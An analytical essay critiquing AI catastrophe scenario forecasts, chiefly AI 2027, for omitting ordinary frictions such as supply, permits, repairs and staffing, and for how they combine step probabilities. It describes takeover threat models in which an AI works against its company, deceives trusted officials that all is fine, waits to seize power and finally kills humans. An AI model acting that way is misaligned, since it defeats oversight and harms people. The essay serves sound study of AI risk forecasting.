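# Omitted mundane frictions in detailed AI catastrophe scenarios

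## Scenario forecasts of AI catastrophe and the ordinary delays they may leave out

A scenario forecast describes one possible future as a story with dates, which its authors present as plausible and partly predictive. Researchers have written several about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the best known can end with AI systems escaping human control or people misusing them on a huge scale. The most detailed go month by month and give figures for budgets, computing power and research speed. Much of the criticism concerns what they leave out, such as permits, spare parts, repairs and staff.

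In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), for example, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028. A superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) plans the factories there, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. This pace raises practical questions about who approved the sites, who made and delivered the motors and bearings, who fixed a press when it broke down, and where the replacement part came from.

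Kokotajlo and colleagues address permits, labour and supply, but not repairs. In their scenario, governments waive permit requirements in the zones, and displaced workers arrive in large numbers for the pay. For supply, they cite the Second World War, when countries switched car factories to making planes and tanks and rerouted materials to match. A superintelligence could presumably manage such a switch faster.

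That may be a reasonable omission in a story that has to cover the whole world. It matters if the factory is an essential step, meaning one whose failure or delay would change the outcome.

### Stories, probabilities, plans and games

A probability forecast gives the probability of a well-defined event, such as a 20% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI can do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer. With enough of these forecasts, one can score the forecaster. A scenario forecast instead gives a date for each event in a chain, usually without a probability for the whole chain.

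The story in *AI 2027* follows a single path and doesn't show the authors' uncertainty. Separate supplements give probability distributions for the main milestones. The year in the title was the authors' single most likely (modal) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later, because AGI could arrive long after 2027 but not much before it. They also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

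Still, they meant the story as a serious forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote. They wrote it one period at a time, scrapped the result and did it again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Scenario planners compare several futures to find plans that hold up in most of them, and they needn't believe in any one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, for example, describes its scenarios as not predictive. Its planners listed 25 factors that could shape the path of AI and kept nine. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations. They discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types. Two of the factors they dropped were an easing of the AI chip shortage and a cut in chip supplies from Taiwan. They reasoned that these work mainly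 through other factors, for instance by slowing the automation of AI research. That's defensible, but it means planners can lose track of chip supply even when they consider hundreds of futures.

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers, and their choices partly determine the story. A tabletop exercise is a wargame in which the players talk through a crisis. Defense One (2026) described one that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran for members of Congress in July 2026. The designers made supply trouble the centre of the crisis. In the scenario, China begins a massive military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, and AI-backed cyberattacks hit the transport and logistics networks that the United States needs to deploy its forces.

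### The main scenarios

*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 before he worked at OpenAI, tells a single story about AI, year by year, up to 2026. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, has more argument and less plot. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human researchers by around 2027 and the US government to take charge soon after.

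*AI 2027* followed on 3 April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030; in the other, the leading company slows down and humans stay in control. The latest scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads. In it, governments act in time, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation, but it intends the later parts as predictions of what would follow if governments took the advice.

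These scenarios are no longer pure fantasy. In late 2026, AI agents do much of the work of AI research. More than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies have signed a letter saying that full automation of that research is close, and the Institute for Progress found some empirical support for this view. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

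### Mundane friction

The idea of friction comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose widow published *On War* in 1832. Clausewitz wrote that everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. He gave the example of a traveller who wants to cover two more stages before night, which should take a few hours on a good road with fresh horses. But the next station has no horses, or bad ones, the country turns hilly, the road is poor, it gets dark, and the traveller is glad to arrive at all. An army faces many more such delays because it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can hold up the rest.

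Mundane friction is ordinary delay or cost from supply, permits, maintenance, staffing or coordination. Unlike a scientific obstacle, where nobody yet knows how to do the task, it arises in work people already know how to do.

Four kinds matter most for AI scenarios:

- Logistics is the work of getting the right thing to the right place. A factory with every machine but one can't open. In *AI 2027* Chinese companies get by on smuggled chips, old chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier, and supply gives them constant trouble.
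- Bureaucratic delay is the time that a decision spends waiting for someone to make it. The Pentagon in the same story wants more of the leading company's AI, but its own procurement process slows it down.
- Maintenance grows with whatever one builds. Suppose that a zone starts the year with 100 machines, wants 200 by the end of it, and loses 20 to wear. It has to build 120, and it needs people or robots who can keep the others running.
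- Coordination means getting separate groups to act on the same understanding. The American company in *AI 2027* has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. It then takes "deployment" to mean public release only, so London hears nothing about the models that it keeps in-house.

*AI 2027* does include ordinary delays, among them three of these examples, but it can be criticized for including fewer once the AI becomes very capable. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) made this point within weeks of the scenario's publication. The newsletter argued that an AI able to do everything better than the best humans would still have to do those things in the world. Once intelligence is plentiful, it is no longer the bottleneck, and obstacles that used to be minor start to matter. The newsletter asked, for example, whether a datacenter full of geniuses could manufacture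 robots as quickly as it updates its own software.

That critique also covers political panic, street protests and workers who won't change their habits. Those may well be important, but a government that shuts down a project out of fear is opposing it, which is different from being slow to process its forms.

It seems right that a superintelligence could greatly reduce friction in a good deal of office work and planning. It could order parts months ahead, fill in every form overnight and redesign a product around whatever component had run short. It seems less able to speed up steps whose timing it doesn't control, such as concrete curing or a court setting its own calendar. But governments can suspend many of their own rules, as they have done in wartime. So "unassailable", the newsletter's word for this friction, is too strong. Still, a scenario with dates needs to explain how long it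 would take a superintelligence to deal with these delays, not just assume that it will.

### Later, less likely, or different

People who bring up friction tend to shift between three claims that need different evidence: that it delays the catastrophe, that it makes the catastrophe less likely, and that it changes the course of events.

Later is the easiest to defend, and on its own it's not very comforting. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, called the timeline a small criticism of *AI 2027*: add 20 years, and do you feel much better? (The same post grants that the extra time would matter, since people need it to find fixes.)

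Less likely takes more work. The critic Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that there was only a very small probability of things going exactly as the story has them. That's true, and it would be true of any story with so many details, including a cheerful one. It doesn't tell us how likely catastrophe is by all routes together. Marcus also took the news that Kokotajlo had moved to later dates as a reason to rest more easily. But a postponement only lowers the total risk if something useful happens in the meantime. (Marcus's own forecast in that post, no AGI during President Trump's second term, looks a lot riskier now than it did then.)

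A delay in building the robot factories could also change the course of events. Late in 2027, the AI could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds off because people could probably still shut it down. It gains power through advice and lobbying instead. If the robots came two years late, the AI would need human electricians and repair crews for two more years, and would have reason to stay patient until then. If the delay hit only the leading company, the Chinese rival two months behind would catch up. Either way, the ending might still be a disaster, but a defence designed for the original scenario could address the wrong threat.

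A delay can make catastrophe less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose friction delays the dangerous moment by five years, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that governments or companies put a working safeguard in place. The chance that they still have none after five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the delay removes roughly two fifths of the risk.

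However, the people building the safeguard also face delays from permits, vacancies and meetings. If these cut their yearly chance of success to one in twenty, the chance of failing five years in a row rises to about 77%, and the same delay removes less than a quarter of the risk. So it's a mistake to count only the friction that slows the AI. Friction could do net harm if it slowed the defenders a lot and the attackers hardly at all. For example, a cyberattack needs no building permit, but replacing the old equipment it exploits takes a budget, a contract and someone to do the installation.

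There are signs of ordinary delays on the defenders' side. Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* describes a hearing at which lawmakers of both parties admitted they were still figuring out how regulation of AI threats would work. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare. The same article lists a gridlocked Congress among the obstacles to that delay.

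### Officials do read these scenarios

Leaving permits out of a scenario forecast is more than a literary flaw, because these forecasts have reached the White House. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Later that month Vice President JD Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance didn't give the title, but there is little doubt that he meant *AI 2027*, and Axios has since reported as fact that he read it.

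Ross Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance didn't know, and worried that China would not pause as well. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reproduces the exchange and concludes that the scenario failed completely if its purpose was to make officials take a pause seriously. A commenter there disagreed, and thought it remarkable that one piece of writing had led a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable. A few sentences in a podcast can't settle that disagreement. They show that Vance read the scenario, or at least wanted people to think he had, but not whether it changed any decision.

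Officials seem to remember forecast dates. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan noticed when the authors moved their dates, and was annoyed. An official who hears "2027" and then "later" may dismiss the whole danger as a false alarm.

Officials also encounter scenarios in other ways, some of which involve little research. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and called this "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call (U.S. Congress, 2025). In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by the research institute RAND, participants act as top U.S. national security officials and must recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of these exercises, in which 119 participants, including senior government officials, faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus.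 *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They had two turns to respond to criminals who had used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

It's hard to know what officials take away from all this, since few are on record. One who is, Representative Michael McCaul, played in the Taiwan game of July 2026. He concluded that the United States must gain a decisive lead in the AI race, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). His conclusion is close to Vance's earlier worry about a pause.

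## What AI 2027 says about factories, agencies and staff

*AI 2027* includes a good deal of ordinary delay, nearly all of it before the end of 2027. After that, factories spread around the world with hardly any delays.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands in for whichever real one leads. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-3, that outdoes the best human coders. AIs then do more and more of the work of designing their successors. The company has a superhuman AI researcher (Agent-4) by September and a superintelligence (Agent-5) by December. In between, a committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against the company. If the committee keeps using it, an enormous industrial build-up follows in 2028 and 2029, and the story reaches its deadly race ending. If the committee stops, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of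 AI.

AI 2027 gives figures for some delays, or at least includes complaints about them. Others disappear because a government waives them or because the AI is capable enough to get around them, and the scenario never mentions a few.

| How the story treats the delay | Step and date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it a cost | AI takes over coding, March 2027 | Algorithms improve only 4 times as fast |
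| Gives it a cost | AI teams do most research, June 2027 | Algorithms improve 10 times as fast, but overall progress is only about 5 times as fast |
| Gives it a cost | New medicines, 2028 | They pass the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faster than ever, at a speed still "excruciatingly slow" |
| Government waives it | Security clearances, May 2027 | The government rushes them through within two months |
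| Government waives it | Special economic zones, 2028 | Factories and labs go up without the usual red tape |
| AI overcomes it | Bureaucracy in OpenBrain's way, November 2027 | Agent-5 takes on the lobbying |
| AI overcomes it | Displaced workers building unfamiliar factories, 2028 | Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses |
| AI overcomes it | Raw materials and energy, 2028 onwards | The zones build mining equipment and solar panels ahead of need |
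| Never comes up | Power connections for new data centres, 2025–26 | OpenBrain's sites draw 6 gigawatts, and none opens late |
| Never comes up | Repairs and spare parts, 2028–30 | Robots and factories multiply without breakdowns |
| Never comes up | Replacing every American chip that runs Agent-5, 2029 | A ceremony marks the change, with no word on how long it took to make the new chips |

Before superintelligence arrives in AI 2027, delays affect steps that the plot depends on. Afterwards, the FDA is the only agency that is still slow, and no part of the takeover depends on a new medicine.

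### Research has to wait for chips and experiments

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which *AI 2027* equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, becomes only 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They guess that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, analyse the results and discuss what to try next. They estimate that the whole process becomes 5 times as fast, close to the 4 in the scenario.

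By June the AIs work like a company within OpenBrain, and algorithms improve 10 times as fast as they would without AI. About half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from extra computing power, which still grows at its usual rate. Overall progress is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the normal rate, which AI 2027 gives as about 5. Because the two halves add up, a slow chip supply holds progress back without capping it. (It would be a cap under Amdahl's law, which covers jobs that can't finish until their slowest part does.) Research would go at half the speed without the human staff, who burn themselves out working in shifts to keep up.

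In September of the AI 2027 scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people. Even with so many superhuman researchers, algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

These are real delays, but the figures for them are guesses, and the dates depend heavily on those figures. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers alone would need 95 years to get from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to one vastly better at everything. They estimate that AI speeds up this work 250-fold at the start and 2,000-fold by the end. The 95 years of work would take about four and a half months at the starting speed and 17 days at the final speed. In the story, this takes about a month. Their simulation gave April 2028 as the median date for superintelligence, four months later than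 in the story, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. They warn that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

An online critique, *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, questions a smaller number from much earlier in the scenario. In early 2026, AI already makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and the critic, who has worked in software development, asks why the figure isn't 10%. Developers can already write fixes and features quickly. The hard part is knowing which ones to write, and this is even harder at a company that is hiring fast. The objection has held up well. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original forecast did, in large part because the modellers now expect smaller speedups before that point.

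### Agencies act as fast as the plot needs

In May 2027 OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon requires a security clearance within two months for everyone who works on its models. Most employees get theirs in time. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some of the others, including non-Americans and people sympathetic to AI safety, who might turn whistleblower. The project hardly notices, since AI does most of the work by then. But those are some of the people most likely to have objected to what came next, so an ordinary staffing problem weakens the defenders and leaves the race more or less alone. (Somebody does leak a memo in October, all the same.)

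In October of the *AI 2027* scenario, the leak appears in the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee. The committee hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* says its writer had never seen the White House spot a problem, gather ten people and complete a vote in a month, and suggests reading the scene as a president privately consulting nine others.

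The committee in AI 2027 forms unrealistically fast, but this helps the people who want to stop, so the missing delay is no reason for comfort. With a realistic delay, there might be no committee until the new year, and OpenBrain would go on using Agent-4 in the meantime because nobody had told it not to. By then, Agent-5 would be advising the people who were supposed to decide.

The slowdown ending requires even more government action. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the rival projects of five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In December the United States tightens export controls and requires tamper-resistant hardware, including location tracking, on all chips. The same critic reasonably wondered how anyone could overhaul so much hardware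 without losing time.

Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, discussed the good ending in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He said the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitics wouldn't allow a long enough pause. So the good ending relies on luck with the science and on agencies acting without delay.

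In AI 2027, members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 about a year after the Pentagon's procurement delays, when the model is about a month old. Copies of it also run on secure systems for classified work. Lifland told AXRP that government would probably adopt AI a bit later than companies do, but that people near the top would see others getting more done with it and feel pressure to follow. That seems plausible for a few dozen officials with a login, but somebody still has to install the system on classified networks and vouch for it, and the story leaves no time for that. The omission matters because Agent-5 gains its power in 2027 by giving advice.

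### Superintelligence first, factories later

The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more engaging, gave the scenario's best defence against complaints about friction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that sceptics expect bottlenecks both in AI itself, above all the supply of computing power, and in automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory or satisfy a regulator. If both are severe, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy (including chip factories), uses the new chips to get a little smarter again, and the whole process takes decades.

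*AI 2027* breaks this loop at the first bottleneck by having its AIs get smarter through better use of the chips OpenBrain already has. The team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with lots of AI help but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and the team expects many such small gains to compound. In the scenario, AI is already superintelligent before it has to deal with building inspections, "in a world which is otherwise unchanged", as Alexander put it.

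This is a good answer for most of 2027. Training Agent-4 doesn't require a new robot factory, so evidence about slow factories has little bearing on when Agent-4 arrives. But several other steps in the scenario are still vulnerable to such delays.

The data centres are factories of a sort, and OpenBrain has to have them running before the takeoff starts. Even the "usual rate" of growth in computing power requires shipments to keep arriving through 2027. AI 2027 has the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still making more than 80% of American AI chips that August, six months after the US and China moved military forces around the island. A blockade would disrupt the supply of chips to Alexander's data centre.

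A deeper objection is that research may not work in isolation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario with *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to change the world over decades. In that view, progress comes from feedback between research and real use, as companies turn inventions into products, people adopt them, and organisations and laws adjust. If AI research needs that feedback, delays in ordinary offices would slow the takeoff itself; otherwise, Alexander is right that they come too late to matter. His argument looks strongest for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker for running a supply chain.

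The defence also doesn't cover anything after December 2027, but it's unclear how much that should reassure anyone. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, and Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return came around then. On this reading, if the factories were built later, people would live longer but wouldn't regain control.

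However, the AI still needs human workers at that stage. Asked why it waits until 2030 to attack, Lifland said that it wants to be very sure its industrial base can run without humans, and added that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. So the killing depends on the factories, even if the loss of control does not. People might not use the extra time, though, because their most trusted adviser, the AI, would be telling them that everything was fine.

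### A million robots a month

The zones reach this output roughly a year after superintelligence. As an example of a fast wartime conversion, Alexander cites Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built at the US government's request. Three years after the request, it was finishing a bomber an hour. Superintelligences would have the same advantages, he argued: money, government backing and existing factories to take over. (In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined.) The scenario also assumes that superintelligences could do in one year what 1940s officials did in three. Alexander wrote "I have to admit I'm skeptical" about that faster pace.

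The number of car plants needed to make a million robots a month depends on how many robots a plant can build in place of each car. Marcus quotes a passage from the scenario in which converting a tenth of American car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, or one for every car they used to make. At that rate, a million a month would take every car plant in the United States, or about one in eight worldwide. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which Alexander cites for the calculations, Todd compares weights instead. A car weighs about 1,500 kilograms and a robot about 80, so even at 50% efficiency, a plant could make about nine robots in place of each car. A tenth of the American plants would then be nearly enough to make a million robots a month.

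Weight seems a poor guide, though, because a robot's joints need precise gears that a car plant doesn't make. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of these gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, but it expects that limit to rise. Not all of the zones' robots are humanoid, but if they were, the zones would need 24 times that supply.

*AI 2027* measures growth after the conversion by how long the robot economy takes to double in size. Today's economy doubles about every 20 years. A car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so *AI 2027* suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself that fast. It takes the doubling times of insects (weeks) and bacteria (hours) as a hint that the time could eventually fall much further. It estimates about a year for the zones alone, and less when their trade with everyone else is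 included.

The comparison with cars is weak because a factory that makes its own weight in cars hasn't reproduced itself. To do that, it would have to make presses, machine tools and wiring, and the machines that make those.

The research group Forethought makes a better version of the argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note published seven weeks after the scenario. According to the note, American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Forethought also thinks physical output might rise about tenfold before robots take over, if AI brings ordinary workers and firms closer to the best ones and office workers move into manual jobs.

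But according to the same note, it will take years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after someone develops a perfect one, which fits badly with a million a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's figures put current humanoid output at around 17,000 a year. Reaching 12 million a year takes between nine and ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, production would reach that rate in the late 2030s. Self-reproducing robots therefore can't explain the first million a month. Converting human factories has to account for nearly all of that output, and Alexander doubts that part.

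AI 2027 leaves out wear and tear, which may matter less than one would think. Suppose a zone could double its machines every year if nothing broke, but each year it loses a fifth of the machines it started with. After three years it has 5.8 times its original stock instead of 8, which puts it about six months behind. That delay would hinder the AI but wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. A greater threat to the AI's plans is a breakdown that an average loss rate doesn't capture, in which one missing part stops a whole production line and every factory waiting for its output.

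In Asterisk's conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easy-to-repair robots. The speaker compared this to Waymo, whose driverless cars basically work but will need years to replace most taxis. The zones in AI 2027, starting from a million robots a month and doubling output every year, would pass 100 million in a little over three years.

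### Critics who expect a slower story

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called it inexcusable that a team of forecasters hadn't reckoned with AI's long history of broken promises. In 2012 people heard that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 they heard that chatbots would stop making things up within months. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that makes phone calls, but it never fully materialised. Marcus wrote that very few major advances get from conception to full implementation in six months, and a delay in one step of the scenario delays every step after it.

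These examples mix scientific obstacles with mundane frictions. Chatbots that invent facts are a scientific obstacle, since nobody knew how to stop them. Driverless cars faced a scientific obstacle at first, then mundane friction as companies took a working system from city to city. This record is a good reason to doubt predictions of quick rollouts, but it's a weaker guide to progress inside a laboratory. Marcus's own forecast of that progress looks wrong so far. He expected systems like Agent-1, the first in the series, to spend years as demos that still needed debugging, but AI companies already rely on such agents for much of their research.

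Marcus also supposed that the scenario requires eight unlikely events, gave each a 5% chance and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The 5% is invented, as he more or less admits, and the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. Lifland argued on AXRP that some of the main steps are closely linked. If AI automates coding early, that is a sign progress takes less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the next steps will probably come sooner too.

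Max Harms shares far more of the scenario's outlook but still finds it "unrealistically smooth". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a series in which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute speak for themselves, Harms attributes the smoothness to the method of asking at each point what would most plausibly happen next. A war, a terrorist attack or a sudden tariff on chips may be unlikely in any given month, but some such event will probably happen, and bad surprises can slow things down more than good ones can speed them up.

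Lifland has since conceded much of this. He gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, though critics would then have criticized whichever ones it chose.

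So it's a little surprising that Harms expects events to run only slightly slower. In Harms's month-by-month version, OpenBrain's rivals are close behind it. AIs like Agent-3 come into use around June 2027 instead of March, ones like Agent-4 around the turn of the year instead of in September, and ones like Agent-5 in 2028. Trouble around Taiwan disrupts the chip supply. Harms also adds a bottleneck that *AI 2027* leaves out, managerial bloat, in which coordinating more and more AI workers uses a fast-growing share of the computing power. But Harms expects the AIs to find ways around the hardware shortage without Taiwan, and humans still lose control in 2028. This is Harms's single most likely path; the median, which includes all the possible interruptions, is around 2030 or 2031.

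Harms also thinks that some obstacles are smaller than the story makes them. A superintelligence may not need special zones if it can persuade people to let it build wherever it likes. It also doesn't need as many humanoid robots at first, because billions of people can already follow instructions quite well. This weakens much of the argument about robot output, including the point about gears, but the AI would have to keep its human workers fed, paid and willing for longer.

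*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) answered the call for alternatives to *AI 2027* with a slower timeline of dangers that fall short of superintelligence. Most of the changes in the republished version made its robotics predictions less bullish.

Lifland's own view has moved in the same direction. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. In the AXRP interview, recorded before *AI 2040* came out, he gave a median of two years for the same stretch, from a slightly lower starting point, and roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. A stretch that long weakens Alexander's defence, because AI would spend years doing very good work in an economy that still has parts shortages, and the world would no longer be "otherwise unchanged" when superintelligence arrived. Governments and safety researchers would have those years too,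 though procurement and hiring would take up some of that time.

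## How added conditions and small delays change a forecast

Adding an event to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. Two things can both be true only if each is true, as Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains, so the probability of both can't exceed the probability of either one. This conjunction rule holds for any events, though people often break it when the details make a good story.

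The rule only sets a ceiling. The actual probability of A and B together is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability of a longer chain is the product of each step's probability given all the earlier steps. Most disputes about long scenarios are about how much the earlier steps change the probability of the later ones.

### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a catastrophe needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

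Now suppose the steps share a cause. There is an 80% chance of a fast world, where AI research goes smoothly, governments remove obstacles, and each step succeeds 97% of the time. There is a 20% chance of a slow world, where each step succeeds only 62% of the time. Each step still has a 90% chance on average (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90), but the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.8 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.62¹⁰, or 59%.

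Multiplying step by step gives the same answer if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. Each success makes the fast world more likely, so the chance of success rises from 90% for the first step to 92% for the second, 94% for the third, and about 97% for the tenth. A forecaster who uses 90% for every step ignores the evidence from the earlier successes.

If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how the steps are related. It would be 90% if a single cause decided every step, and zero if exactly one step always failed, with each equally likely to be the one. Likewise, Marcus gave eight events a 5% chance each, and the chance of all eight could be as high as 5%, rather than the 4 in 100 billion you get by multiplying.

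Steps can also interfere with each other. If a chip factory and a power station need the same electricians, finishing one on time makes the other more likely to be late. So someone who lists ten frictions, or ten steps towards disaster, still has to explain how they affect one another.

### An unlikely story with a likely ending

A detailed story is almost always unlikely to happen exactly as written. Suppose a scenario has ten details, each of which could go three equally likely ways. The chance of the exact story is 1 in 59,049, but if half of the combinations end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is still 50%. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A 7–3 vote would make the story false but change nothing else.

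A delay may block only one route to an AI takeover. Suppose an AI could take control either by building robot factories or by persuading people to do its work, and each route has an independent 40% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. If slow factory construction halves the first route's chance, the total falls to 52%. A chip shortage that halved both chances would lower the total to 36%.

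Listing alternative routes to an outcome can also mislead. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, and a writer can always raise that figure by thinking of another route. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about inflating a probability this way. Its title refers to the multiple-stage fallacy, the better-known opposite mistake of making an outcome look too unlikely by dividing it into many required steps.

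### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, objected to people who list the stages an event has to go through, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them to get a tiny number. The main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 named six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave each stage 50%, for a total of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. (Trump won the nomination.)

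Yudkowsky identified several mistakes in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People use the probability a stage seems to have today instead of its probability if all the earlier stages had happened. Even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by then. People also forget that the outcome may be possible without a particular stage. And they are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, so adding stages can drive the estimated probability of anything towards zero.

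Another target was the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Some readers said they couldn't see the supposed mistakes in the estimate, but one found a likely problem. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also reduce most of the later dangers.

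The name wrongly suggests that breaking an event into stages is itself a fallacy. Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid, and according to another commenter, the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did it all the time. Silver's famous miss shows the need to check whether the later probabilities are high enough, given everything that has supposedly happened by then, but one miss doesn't show that the method usually gives answers that are too low.

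The same check applies to pessimists. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character argues that two dozen things may change once people can no longer correct an AI, and that even if people foresee 18 of them, some of their solutions will fail on the first try. The other character asks whether this argument resembles the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of the 18 solutions had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 15% of the time. The chance could be far higher if one good method solved most of the problems.

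### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known test case is a long report by a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The systems in question make plans, understand how power works, and outdo the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. In 2023 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave their own numbers for the same premises, which Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

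| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
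| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5%, raised in 2022 to over 10% | 1% |

Carlsmith was open about the estimate's weaknesses. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. A version with three premises also came to about 5%, but Carlsmith admitted to being used to thinking in terms of six.

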